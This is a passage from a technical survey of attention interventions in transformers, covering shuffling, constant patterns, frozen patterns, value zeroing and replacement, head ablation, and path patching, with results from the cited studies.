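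The adversary's weights can guide the simple model poorly and still describe the adversary accurately. The adversary's hidden state at "was" may contain the verdict of the whole review, in which case the adversary does get the verdict from that position. The simple model has no such hidden state, so it gets only the word "was" there.

Later papers criticised both sides. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) agrees that nobody would rely on weights a model never produces, and trains models whose actual weights could mislead an auditor. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary that must also copy the base model's mistakes will tend towards similar attention, so the test limits how different the weights can become. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training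 didn't yield different weights on question answering or on inference between sentences. Different weights may therefore be easy to find only in simple classification.

The shuffling experiment remains a valid intervention regardless of one's view of heatmaps. It shows that the output often depends little on how attention weight is distributed when the hidden states are held fixed. It can't show which weights another model would learn, nor does the trained adversary reveal which words this model used.

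### Constant patterns in a transformer

The recurrent models usually mixed the words together before applying attention. In a transformer, attention does the mixing, layer after layer, so replacing every pattern should be a much harsher test. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of transformers that read a whole text in both directions and don't generate text word by word.

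One experiment replaced each head's attention pattern with a fixed average, computed entry by entry over a set of unlabelled texts. Information still moves between positions, but the attention weights no longer depend on the words in the input. A small classifier was then trained on the vectors from all layers of the edited model, with the transformer's own parameters frozen, and compared with a classifier trained on the unedited model.

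Replacing every attention pattern with a constant one lowered scores by a relative 8% on average across six tasks. Replacing half of them usually made little difference. To choose that half, Hassid and colleagues gave each head an adjustable mixture of its own pattern and the constant one, trained the mixing proportions together with the classifier, and replaced the heads whose mixtures gave the least weight to their own patterns. Choosing heads at random led to lower scores. When every pattern was constant, the stronger models lost more than the weaker ones.

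The 8% looks small partly because the classifier can do much of the task without attention. The paper also reports results with every pattern set to zero, so that the heads contribute nothing. The last column below uses those results as a baseline and gives the share of attention's benefit that remained with constant patterns in the smaller RoBERTa model.

| Task | Original | Constant average | Zero | Benefit kept |
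|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Is the film comment positive? (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Which words name people, places and so on? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| What part of speech is each word? | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

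The percentages are rough, especially for MRPC, because the scores have only two decimals. Still, constant patterns kept almost all of the benefit when the model labelled single words and about a quarter when it had to relate two sentences. This makes sense if labelling a word depends mostly on its neighbours, which a fixed pattern can attend to. In about 90% of the averaged patterns, each token mostly attended to itself or to nearby words. Averages from the MNLI texts also worked about as well on the other tasks as averages from those tasks' own texts, as expected if the patterns mainly encode position.

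The paper gives the largest drop as 20%, but the CoLA score in the table falls by about a third. The 20% figure may refer to points on the scale or to an average over tasks.

Performance fell much more on the task the models were trained for, filling in masked words. Their log perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, rose by 1 to 1.5, from about 2. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models being specialised for that task, because the log perplexity of ELECTRA, which has a different training objective, rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started at 3.51, about as bad as the others were after the edit, so its score had less room to get worse. A simpler explanation is that a classifier trained after the edit can adapt to the altered vectors, and that predicting an exact word depends more on attention patterns that vary with the text.

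### A pattern that depends only on relative position

A constant attention pattern should work best when each position has a fixed meaning. The robot-control model π0.5 comes close to this. It plans 50 actions at a time, with one token per action, so the tenth action token always represents the tenth step. Each action token can attend to all the other action tokens, the camera images and the instruction. The robot carries out the first five actions, and then the model makes a new plan.

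Zheng and colleagues overwrote the weights among the action tokens in all 18 layers. They left the weights on the images and instruction alone, together with the total weight $m_i$ that each action token $i$ gave to the action tokens. For each head they averaged the weights by relative position, which gives a profile $T(\Delta)$ of how much attention goes to the token $\Delta$ steps later, or earlier if $\Delta$ is negative. The new weights were

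$$a_{ij}' = m_i\,\frac{T(j-i)}{\sum_{k} T(k-i)}$$

The experiment covered three tasks: opening a drawer, turning on a microwave and closing a fridge. The profile for each task came from the other two tasks. The comparisons were uniform weights and two scrambled versions of the profile.

| Weights among action tokens | Successes in 150 attempts | Spread of the planned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58 | 1.00 |
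| Shared profile by relative position | 64 | 0.75 |
| Profile with its relative positions shuffled | 5 | 0.19 |
| Profile with the tokens read permuted | 6 | 0.10 |
| Uniform | 6 | 0.02 |

The spread is the typical distance between an action and the average action in the same plan, relative to the unedited model. It was measured on a separate sample. With uniform weights, every action token receives the same average of the others, so the 50 actions become almost identical. The scrambled profiles were about as concentrated as the original, so they must have failed because they sent attention to the wrong places.

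The gain from 58 to 64 could easily be due to chance, as the confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +10.9 percentage points. Any harm would hardly have shown on the microwave task, since the unedited model succeeded in only 4 of 50 attempts. On two further tasks, the same kind of profile reduced successes from 23 to 14 out of 50 (opening a cabinet) and from 34 to 21 (moving an object), so a profile from some tasks doesn't suit every other task. The experiment also doesn't show that the robot can do without input-dependent attention, because attention to the images and the instruction could still vary.

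Permuting the attention weights did severe damage here, whereas shuffling them in the recurrent classifiers often changed little. Editing several layers together also had a much larger effect than editing one. Making the weights uniform in any one layer left a spread of at least 0.59, while doing so in layers 6 to 11 together reduced it to 0.17.

### Setting the weight between chosen tokens

A narrower edit overwrites only the weights between particular tokens. To map the connections in a prompt, a researcher can set $a_{ij}$ to 0 in every head for one pair of tokens, record the change in the logit difference, and repeat for every pair. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", zeroing the weight that the final "to" gives to "John" should make the answer "John" less likely. Zeroing its weight on "Mary" might make "John" more likely if some head was copying the wrong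 name, so the map can include connections that hurt the correct answer as well as ones that help it.

Zeroing the attention between two tokens near the start of a prompt may have a large effect that reflects general damage more than the loss of information the task requires. The second token can attend only to the first token and itself, so zeroing one attention weight may remove most of what a head gathers there. Every later token that attends to the second one then receives an abnormal vector.

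The weight can also be set to a chosen level above zero. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, do this with a technique from their earlier work called Modifying Heads. It makes the total weight from one token to a group of tokens $\mathcal{Y}$ equal to a target $C$ by giving every token in the group the score

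$$s_{ij}' = \log\!\left(\frac{C}{|\mathcal{Y}|\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin \mathcal{Y}} e^{s_{ik}}\right)$$

The edit acts on the scores but fixes the result after the softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a target of 0.99 for token 2 gives weights of 0.009, 0.99 and 0.001, so the other two tokens keep their proportions. Unlike a fixed bias, the edit brings the weight to the same level in every head. For a single token whose weight was $a_j$, the head output moves by

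$$z' - z = \frac{C - a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(v_j - z)$$

Maka and colleagues change attention weights in this way to study words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. For example, English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. The model scores several versions of a translation that differ in one word, and is counted as correct if it gives the right version the highest probability. If accuracy falls when a head's weight on the noun is set to 0.01, the model depends on that head's attention to the noun for this task. If accuracy rises when the weight is set to 0.99, more attention from that head would help. A head can also attend to the noun without intervention, yet show neither effect when its weight is changed. Maka and colleagues find that the average attention a head gives to such a connection doesn't necessarily relate to the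 model's performance, which they take as a sign of redundancy among heads.

Testing every head with every kind of connection takes thousands of runs, even in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Maka and colleagues therefore compute gradients with respect to the attention weights and run the full edit only on the combinations that the gradients rank highest. This cuts the computation by more than 96%. The ranking is useful but imperfect, with an average precision of 0.45 to 0.68 across seven tests (1 would be perfect) at finding the combinations that improve accuracy. This is probably in part because a gradient describes a small change to one weight with the others held fixed, while the edit may raise a weight from near 0 to 0.99 and shrink the others.

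### Freezing the pattern while the input changes

To freeze an attention pattern, the researcher stores the attention weights from an unedited run and keeps them fixed while changing something else, such as a word in the prompt or a vector in an earlier layer. The head then reads from the same positions in the same proportions, so its output can change only if the content at those positions changes.

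Suppose a change to the input turns the weights $a_j$ into $a_j'$ and the values $v_j$ into $v_j'$. The change in the head output has three parts:

$$z' - z = \sum_j a_j (v_j' - v_j) + \sum_j (a_j' - a_j)\,v_j + \sum_j (a_j' - a_j)(v_j' - v_j)$$

A run with frozen weights measures only the first sum. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens whose values are 1 and 0, so its output is 0.9. A change to the input shifts the weights to 0.5 and 0.5 and the values to 1 and 4, and the output rises to 2.5. With the old weights and the new values, the output rises only to 1.3. With the new weights and the old values, it falls to 0.5. These two effects, +0.4 and -0.4, cancel, so the whole net increase of 1.6 comes from the last sum. That sum is large because the head's attention shifted towards the token whose value had changed, and neither run measures it on its own.

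Researchers also freeze the patterns of heads they are not studying, to stop those heads from compensating for an edit, which is a form of self-repair. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of the heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to change one kind of behaviour. When they froze the patterns of all other heads, editing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that later heads otherwise start attending to the information when an earlier one stops, but leave a detailed test for future work. Because freezing prevents the other heads from adjusting, it shows more clearly what the edited heads do but predicts less accurately how the whole model would behave without them.

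### Why did the model look there?

Anthropic's researchers also freeze attention patterns when they build attribution graphs. Each graph describes how a model processed one prompt. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that researchers can often label with a meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones. When the attention weights are held constant, an attention layer only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results, so the contributions passing through it add up exactly.

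The graph treats the attention weights as given. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. Kamath and colleagues point out that this edge shows only that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", not why it attended to that word rather than another. They say this omission makes the graph useless for many prompts.

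Their remedy, query-key attribution, splits up the attention score. Let $f_m(i)$ be the strength of feature $m$ at position $i$ and $u_m$ its direction. Leaving aside position encodings and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$q_i^{\top} k_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\,f_n(j)\; u_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, u_n \;+\; \text{terms from biases and unexplained parts}$$

Each term measures how much one feature at the reading position and one feature at the position being read together raise or lower the score. In the heads that carried "Sally" forward, the large terms suggested that the heads attended to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. To check this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from only the selected heads' score computation. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

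A graph edge may combine contributions from many heads, so researchers also need to know which ones to examine. Kamath and colleagues compute a head loading, the part of an edge that passes through each head. This becomes impractical when an edge spans many layers, because the number of possible paths through successive heads grows exponentially. They therefore identify features in the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one attention layer. With this approach, however, contributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the particular prompt.

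When a prompt asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when the prompt says red instead, it answers "No". Both answers drew on similar features at the word "banana", so those features alone didn't explain the difference. Head loadings explained it by showing that the edges ran through different heads. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another when they clashed. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen patterns includes only the result of comparing the colour with "banana", because the model makes that comparison while computing the attention scores.

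The method explains scores, but a token's attention weight depends on how its score compares with those of other tokens. A term that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect on the weights, even if it is the largest term. A token may also receive the most weight because something lowered the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for those tokens too, but they still have to pick out the important ones by hand. Their evidence so far consists of case studies on single prompts, and in some of them unexplained parts of the vectors hid earlier steps. In a multiple-choice question, for example, they could show that the model attends to a "correct answer" feature, but could not fully explain how that feature arose.

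## What do edits to the value vectors show?

When the attention pattern is frozen, a head's output can change only through the value vectors. A value edit makes such a change deliberately. If it turns $v_j$ into $v_j'$, the head output at position $i$ changes by

$$z_i' - z_i = a_{ij}\,(v_j' - v_j)$$

The effect on the head therefore depends on the token's attention weight and on how far its value vector moves.

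### The length of what a head reads

By this formula, zeroing the value vector of a token should have little effect if the vector is short, even if the token's attention weight is large. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how common tokens with large weights and short value vectors are. For each pair of positions, they computed $\|a_{ij}\,W_O v_j\|$, the length of token $j$'s contribution after the output projection. This length equals the distance the projected head output would move if $v_j$ were set to zero, but computing it requires no edit.

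Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of the projected value $W_O v_j$ typically varied by about 22% around a head's mean, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For some tokens this variation offset the attention weights. BERT's input has a separator marker after each paragraph, and earlier work had found that the separator gets a lot of attention although changing its weight doesn't affect the predictions. The rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its projected value was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator's contribution was small, which supports the idea that heads attend to it when there is no relevant information to retrieve.

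BERT also reduces the influence of common words, mostly by making their projected value vectors shorter. Rarer words had longer projected values (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, found a similar pattern in small language models with an added gate that can shrink each value vector. After training, the gates most strongly shrank the value vectors of newlines, punctuation and words such as "the" and "and".

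The length measure also gave better word alignments than attention weights did in a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, Kobayashi and colleagues picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution as measured by length, and compared the choice with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

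However, length does not account for direction. Contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3, but they cancel out in the output. The measure also leaves out the rest of the layer. A follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), added the residual connection and layer normalisation and concluded that attention between tokens affects the intermediate vectors less than researchers had assumed.

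### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, carry out the edit and follow it to the end of the layer. Their method, Value Zeroing, works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and store the vectors that enter the chosen layer.
2. Set token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head of that layer, keeping all queries, keys and attention weights.
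3. Compute the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, layer normalisation and the MLP.
4. For each token $i$, measure the cosine distance between its new output vector and the original one.
5. Repeat for every token $j$ and every layer.

The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the output at one position changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the distance is 0.04. The result for each layer is a table showing how much each token's vector depends on each of the other tokens. A sentence of 20 tokens requires 20 recalculations of every layer, about as much work as 20 extra runs of the model.

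Mohebbi and colleagues leave the token in the layer's input because removing it would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention pattern they are studying.

There is no record of which words a model used to make a prediction, so the method was tested on sentences where grammar makes only one word relevant. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the model must choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures" determines which is correct. The dataset contained 4,276 such items from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical contrasts, and half of the items were used for testing. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, and in 99% after extra training on the task.

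For each item, the researchers rescaled the scores of all tokens to sum to 1 and measured the cue word's share. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Including the lengths of the value vectors helped considerably, and Value Zeroing gave the cue word a larger share than other measures of mixing between tokens did. RoBERTa and ELECTRA showed the same pattern. The rescaling hides how much mixing took place, because the shares sum to 1 even in a layer that mixes almost nothing.

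Two further tests compared the scores with independent measurements. The first trained a classifier to detect whether the cue word was singular or plural from each layer's vector at the masked position, then checked whether the classifier performed better in layers where the score favoured the cue. The second replaced one input word at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded the drop in the correct answer's probability. Each table cell gives the rank correlation before and after the extra training.

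| Score | With the classifier, across layers | With blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weight | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Length of the weighted value | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Length, with residual connection and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 / −0.99 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value Zeroing did best of the methods compared, but these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The correlations with the classifier use only 12 layers, too few to distinguish 0.65 from 0.52 with confidence. The classifier also improves steadily with depth, so any score that rises with depth will correlate well with it. Stronger evidence comes from layers 4 and 9, where the trained model's classifier improved sharply and Value Zeroing also gave the cue more weight.

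Every method's scores correlate weakly with the effects of blanking out words. The comparison itself may be part of the reason, because blanking out a word also changes the queries and keys, a side effect that Value Zeroing avoids. The model may also get the same information elsewhere when a word is blanked out.

Later work extended the method beyond text encoders. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applied it to speech models, including models with a separate decoder. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applied it to models that generate text word by word, to see which of several grammatical cues shapes the vector the model uses to predict the target word.

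### Does the model need a value, or this value?

If zeroing a value damages the output, the model may have needed that token's content, or it may only have needed a vector of roughly the usual size. Value replacement helps to separate the two. The researcher takes the value $\tilde{v}_j$ from a run on another input and rescales it to the original length:

$$v_j' = \|v_j\|\,\frac{\tilde{v}_j}{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}$$

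The attention weights and the length stay the same, so only the direction changes. Together, zeroing and replacement have four possible results:

| Zeroing | Replacement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | The output doesn't depend on this value, or other tokens supply the same content |
| Harmful | Harmless | The model needs something there, but the donor's value will do |
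| Harmless | Harmful | The model can do without the value, but wrong content misleads it |
| Harmful | Harmful | The model probably needs this particular content |

Zheng and colleagues use this design on a robot-control model. Their donor value comes from the same position in another starting state of the same task, so it is a plausible vector for that position. They repeat the test with two other donors, because a single donor could happen to resemble the original or be unusually disruptive. They also repeat it with other positions as controls.

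Replacing a value vector can move the head output farther than zeroing it. If the old and new values have the same length and form an angle $\theta$, replacement moves the output by $2\,a_j\|v_j\|\sin(\theta/2)$, while zeroing moves it by $a_j\|v_j\|$. These distances are equal at 60 degrees, and at 90 degrees replacement moves the output 1.4 times as far. The harm from a replacement should therefore be compared with the size of the change it caused. Values with equal lengths before the output projection can also have different lengths after it, because $W_O$ can stretch some directions more than others.

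Other studies swap value vectors without fixing their length. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of instructions, such as rules for vegan cooking, and a retrieved text. The text either fitted the instructions or contained cues that broke them, such as the eggs in a classic tiramisu. Across nine models, 25.7% of answers were valid when the text conflicted with the instructions, compared with 78.2% and 72.8% for two kinds of supportive text.

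In four open models, the researchers reran the conflicting prompt and computed the attention output at one of the first steps of the answer with values, weights or both from the supportive run. They measured how much the log probability of valid answers rose relative to that of invalid ones. Replacing only the values produced 64.8% to 82.6% of the gain from replacing both, while replacing only the weights produced 8.5% to 15.1%. The remaining 9% to 23% required both changes together, which fits the interaction term derived for frozen patterns.

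Attention weights may still matter considerably in this task. A value vector in a later layer contains information that earlier attention layers brought to that token, so the exchanged values may include the effects of earlier differences in attention. When Jiang and colleagues exchanged only the values in the retrieved text, the gain was only 20% to 57% as large, so much of the conflict had evidently already spread to other tokens. The two retrieved texts also differ in wording, so the comparison depends on how the experimenters matched tokens between them.

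The intervention had a modest effect on finished answers. When generation continued after it, the share of valid answers rose by 5.9 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 5.5 in Qwen3-14B. By comparison, the gap between conflicting and supportive texts was more than 40 points in both models.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) keeps a run's values but replaces its attention weights with those from another run, using models that apply the same layers repeatedly. The first run's input starts at C and contains the link C→D. The second run's input starts at A and contains A→B and C→E. With the first run's attention pattern and the second run's values, the model should read the record for C, which now leads to E. The answer changed to E in 77.8% of cases in one model and 71.1% in another. Copying the whole head output, which includes the first run's values, produced D in 80.9% and 93.8%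 of cases, respectively. In these models, the attention pattern usually selected the record, and the values determined the answer.

Replacement can also test how much context a value vector needs. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) trained models in which some layers used values that depended only on the token itself. The models' predictions improved when the last third of the layers used these values, but got worse when every layer did. These models had adapted to the change during training, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model's deep value vectors lack useful context. Testing that would require replacing the values in an already trained model.

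### Adding junk to short values

Value edits can also add something the model didn't put there. Wang did this at evaluation time, targeting the tokens with the shortest value vectors in each head. In the main version, these were the shortest quarter. Each of their values became

$$v_j' = v_j + \varepsilon\, m\, u_j$$

where $m$ is the median value length in that head, $u_j$ is a direction of length 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the dose. For "structured junk", $u_j$ was the direction of a real value vector from the same head at a random position, almost always in another text. Other versions took the vector from the same text or drew $u_j$ at random.

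The table shows how much a dose of 0.4 raised the prediction loss of five Pythia models. The loss is in nats, so a rise of 0.5 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to about 61% of its former level.

| Model | Real value, other text | Real value, same text | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.94 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
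| Pythia-1.4B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

At doses up to 0.8, structured junk from another text raised the loss about 1.5 to 3 times as much as random noise of the same length. At a dose of 1.6, the difference mostly disappeared because every version was destructive. Junk from the same text was usually at least as harmful, so the damage didn't depend on the content coming from another text.

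Averaging explains part of the difference. If 100 corrupted tokens equally share a total attention weight of 0.5, perturbations in independent random directions largely cancel, and the head output moves by about $0.05\,\varepsilon m$, compared with $0.5\,\varepsilon m$ when all the perturbations point in the same direction. Real value vectors from one head probably share some direction, so corruption made from them would cancel less than random noise.

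A control in one of Wang's own models, with 124 million parameters, supports this explanation but shows that it is incomplete. When the shorter half of the values was corrupted at a dose of 0.4, independent noise raised the loss by 0.03 nats, a random direction shared by all corrupted tokens raised it by 0.10, and structured junk raised it by 0.48. Real value vectors therefore do more damage than even noise that doesn't cancel, perhaps because later layers respond more strongly to the directions the model normally uses. Structured junk raised the loss about 15 times as much as independent noise here, compared with one and a half to three times as much in the Pythia models, so the ratio isn't constant across transformers.

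The damage also depended on how much attention the corrupted tokens received. In the ordinary 124-million-parameter model, these tokens, the quarter with the shortest value vectors, received 36% of the attention, and structured junk at a dose of 0.4 raised the loss by 0.110 nats. Wang also trained a version in which heads could place attention on an extra position with a value vector of zero. In that version, the corrupted tokens received 20% of the attention, and the loss rose by only 0.021 nats.

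Zeroing would have missed this vulnerability, because setting an already short value vector to zero changes little. A model can depend on a token's value being short, as with attention sinks, and only an edit that lengthens the value will reveal this. We can't tell from these results how the models would respond if the same junk replaced the values that carry most of the content.

### How widely a value edit acts

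Editing a token's value vector affects every position that attends to the token and every head that shares the vector. Value Zeroing can still measure the effect on each position separately because it stops at the end of the layer, before the positions exchange information again. If the run continues to the final answer, the changes at all these positions can contribute, and the result no longer identifies which position mattered.

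Editing what a single position reads avoids this. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models, swaps the values in chosen heads while the model processes one token, and leaves that token's attention weights unchanged. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) similarly limits its edits to what the answer positions read, but swaps the keys along with the values. This can also change the attention weights, so a changed answer could come from different content, different weights or both.

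A value edit does not show why the head attended to the token, and neither does an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns.

Another problem with zeroing is that a value of zero may be unlike any value the head normally uses. In the two BERT heads for which Kobayashi and colleagues give the range, every projected value had a norm of at least 0.96. Later layers receive only the weighted sum, so this hardly matters for a token with 2% of the attention. But if a token has 90% of the attention, zeroing its value can remove most of the head's output. Substituting the token's average value avoids this but, like averaging a head's output, leaves constant content in place and so can't show its effect.

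## What do edits to a head's output show?

A head's output combines where the head attended with the information it moved from there, and an edit to the output changes both together. The simplest form of head ablation sets the output to zero. At any one position, this has the same effect as zeroing every value vector the head reads. If the model's answer gets worse, the head was adding something useful there. The result doesn't show whether the head mattered because it attended to the right token or because it supplied content that no other component had. It also doesn't show which earlier components influenced the head. But ablation needs only one edited run per head and prompt, so researchers could use it early on to estimate how many heads a model needs.

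### How many heads can a model lose?

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, set to 1 normally and 0 to ablate the head. They tested BERT and an English-to-French translation model without retraining either. The translation model has an encoder that processes the English sentence and a decoder that generates the French one, each with six layers and 16 heads per attention layer. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, was 36.05.

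Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, only 8 changed BLEU significantly when ablated alone, and 4 of those ablations raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points. At the significance level used (0.01), chance alone would produce about one such result in 96 tests.

Michel and colleagues then kept only the best head in one layer at a time. This made no significant difference in any layer of BERT, which they tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model also performed well with one head in most layers, but its score fell by more than 13.5 BLEU points when they did this in the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder.

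Ablating heads in many layers together did more damage. To decide the order, they ranked heads by the average sensitivity of the loss $L$ to each switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others could score close to zero. Removing about 20% of the heads in the translation model, or 40% of those in BERT, caused no noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply when more were removed. A head that the model can lose on its own without harm may therefore be essential once others are gone, for example if they supplied the same information.

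In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed a much larger share of heads during training. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and added a penalty for open gates to the training objective. In an English-to-Russian model, closing 38 of the encoder's 48 gates lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, a simpler task, closing 44 lowered it by 0.25. Heads that attended to a neighbouring word or to a grammatically related one were removed last.

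Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take on new functions. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. Their result shows how few heads the model needs after further training, whereas the earlier ablations show how many it can lose without retraining.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers one theoretical reason why so many heads are dispensable. It studies a simplified model with $H$ heads and data containing $F$ hidden features. About $H - F$ heads can be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. If real models behave similarly, the number of spare heads depends on how many features the test data require, and a narrow benchmark will make a model look more redundant than it is.

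Work on later models has focused more on which heads a particular behaviour needs. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites research with learned gates in which some heads help and others interfere, and a head's effect can depend on the context and on other heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 1,152 heads in its language part, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* identifies 16 heads whose outputs largely determine which part of an image an answer comes from. Replacing the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers changed which part the answer came from in at most 0.1% of cases. This fits the 2019 findings, since a behaviour that relies on a few heads will continue when most others are removed.

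### Path patching

A researcher can alter a head's query, key and value inputs separately to find out why the head matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task introduced earlier, using a technique they called path patching. In the example followed here, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to" should end with "Mary" because John is the giver. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the average logit difference was 3.56. For each sentence, the researchers wrote an altered version with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

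Path patching measures the effect of an upstream head on one input of a downstream head:

1. Run the model on the original and altered prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the upstream head its output from the altered prompt, but hold all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs can respond to the change.
3. Record the query, key or value that the downstream head would now compute.
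4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that query, key or value, and let everything after it respond.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 rules out routes that pass through a third head. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the upstream head's output. If we ignore the MLPs and layer normalisation, the immediate effects on the downstream head are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{through the query:}\quad & s_{ij}' - s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q\Delta)^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \\
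\text{through the key:}\quad & s_{ij}' - s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} W_K \Delta}{\sqrt{d_k}} \\
\text{through the value:}\quad & z_i' - z_i = a_{ij}\, W_V \Delta
\end{aligned}$$

The query and key routes change where the downstream head attends, while the value route changes the information it moves. To alter the query, the upstream head must write at position $i$, the position the downstream head attends from, whereas altering a key or value requires writing at token $j$.

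### What head 8.6 contributes

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and researchers number both from 0, so head 8.6 is in the ninth layer. Wang and colleagues found it by working backwards from the answer.

The researchers started with the heads that affect the logits directly. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 along this direct path greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, called Name Movers, gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. The researchers then computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-ranked tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Name Movers therefore copy whichever name they attend to, so their attention must determine whether they copy "Mary" or "John".

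Path patching into the Name Movers' queries then identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching the paths from all four heads to those queries at once shifted the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Head 8.6 therefore helps steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues call the group S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

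The same technique gave a different result for the inputs of these four heads. Their values mattered most, the keys of some heads also had an effect, and their queries had no significant direct effect. From the last position, the four heads gave the second "John" 51% of their attention on average. So head 8.6 picks up information at the second "John" and carries it to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the Name Movers. This information helps other heads find the answer, but an ablation that lowered the logit difference might suggest that head 8.6 carries the answer itself.

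Wang and colleagues tested two possible clues: the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. They replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from prompts that gave conflicting clues. For example, swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause reverses the position clue but keeps the name clue. The table shows the resulting logit difference.

| Name clue | Original position clue | Reversed position clue |
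|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

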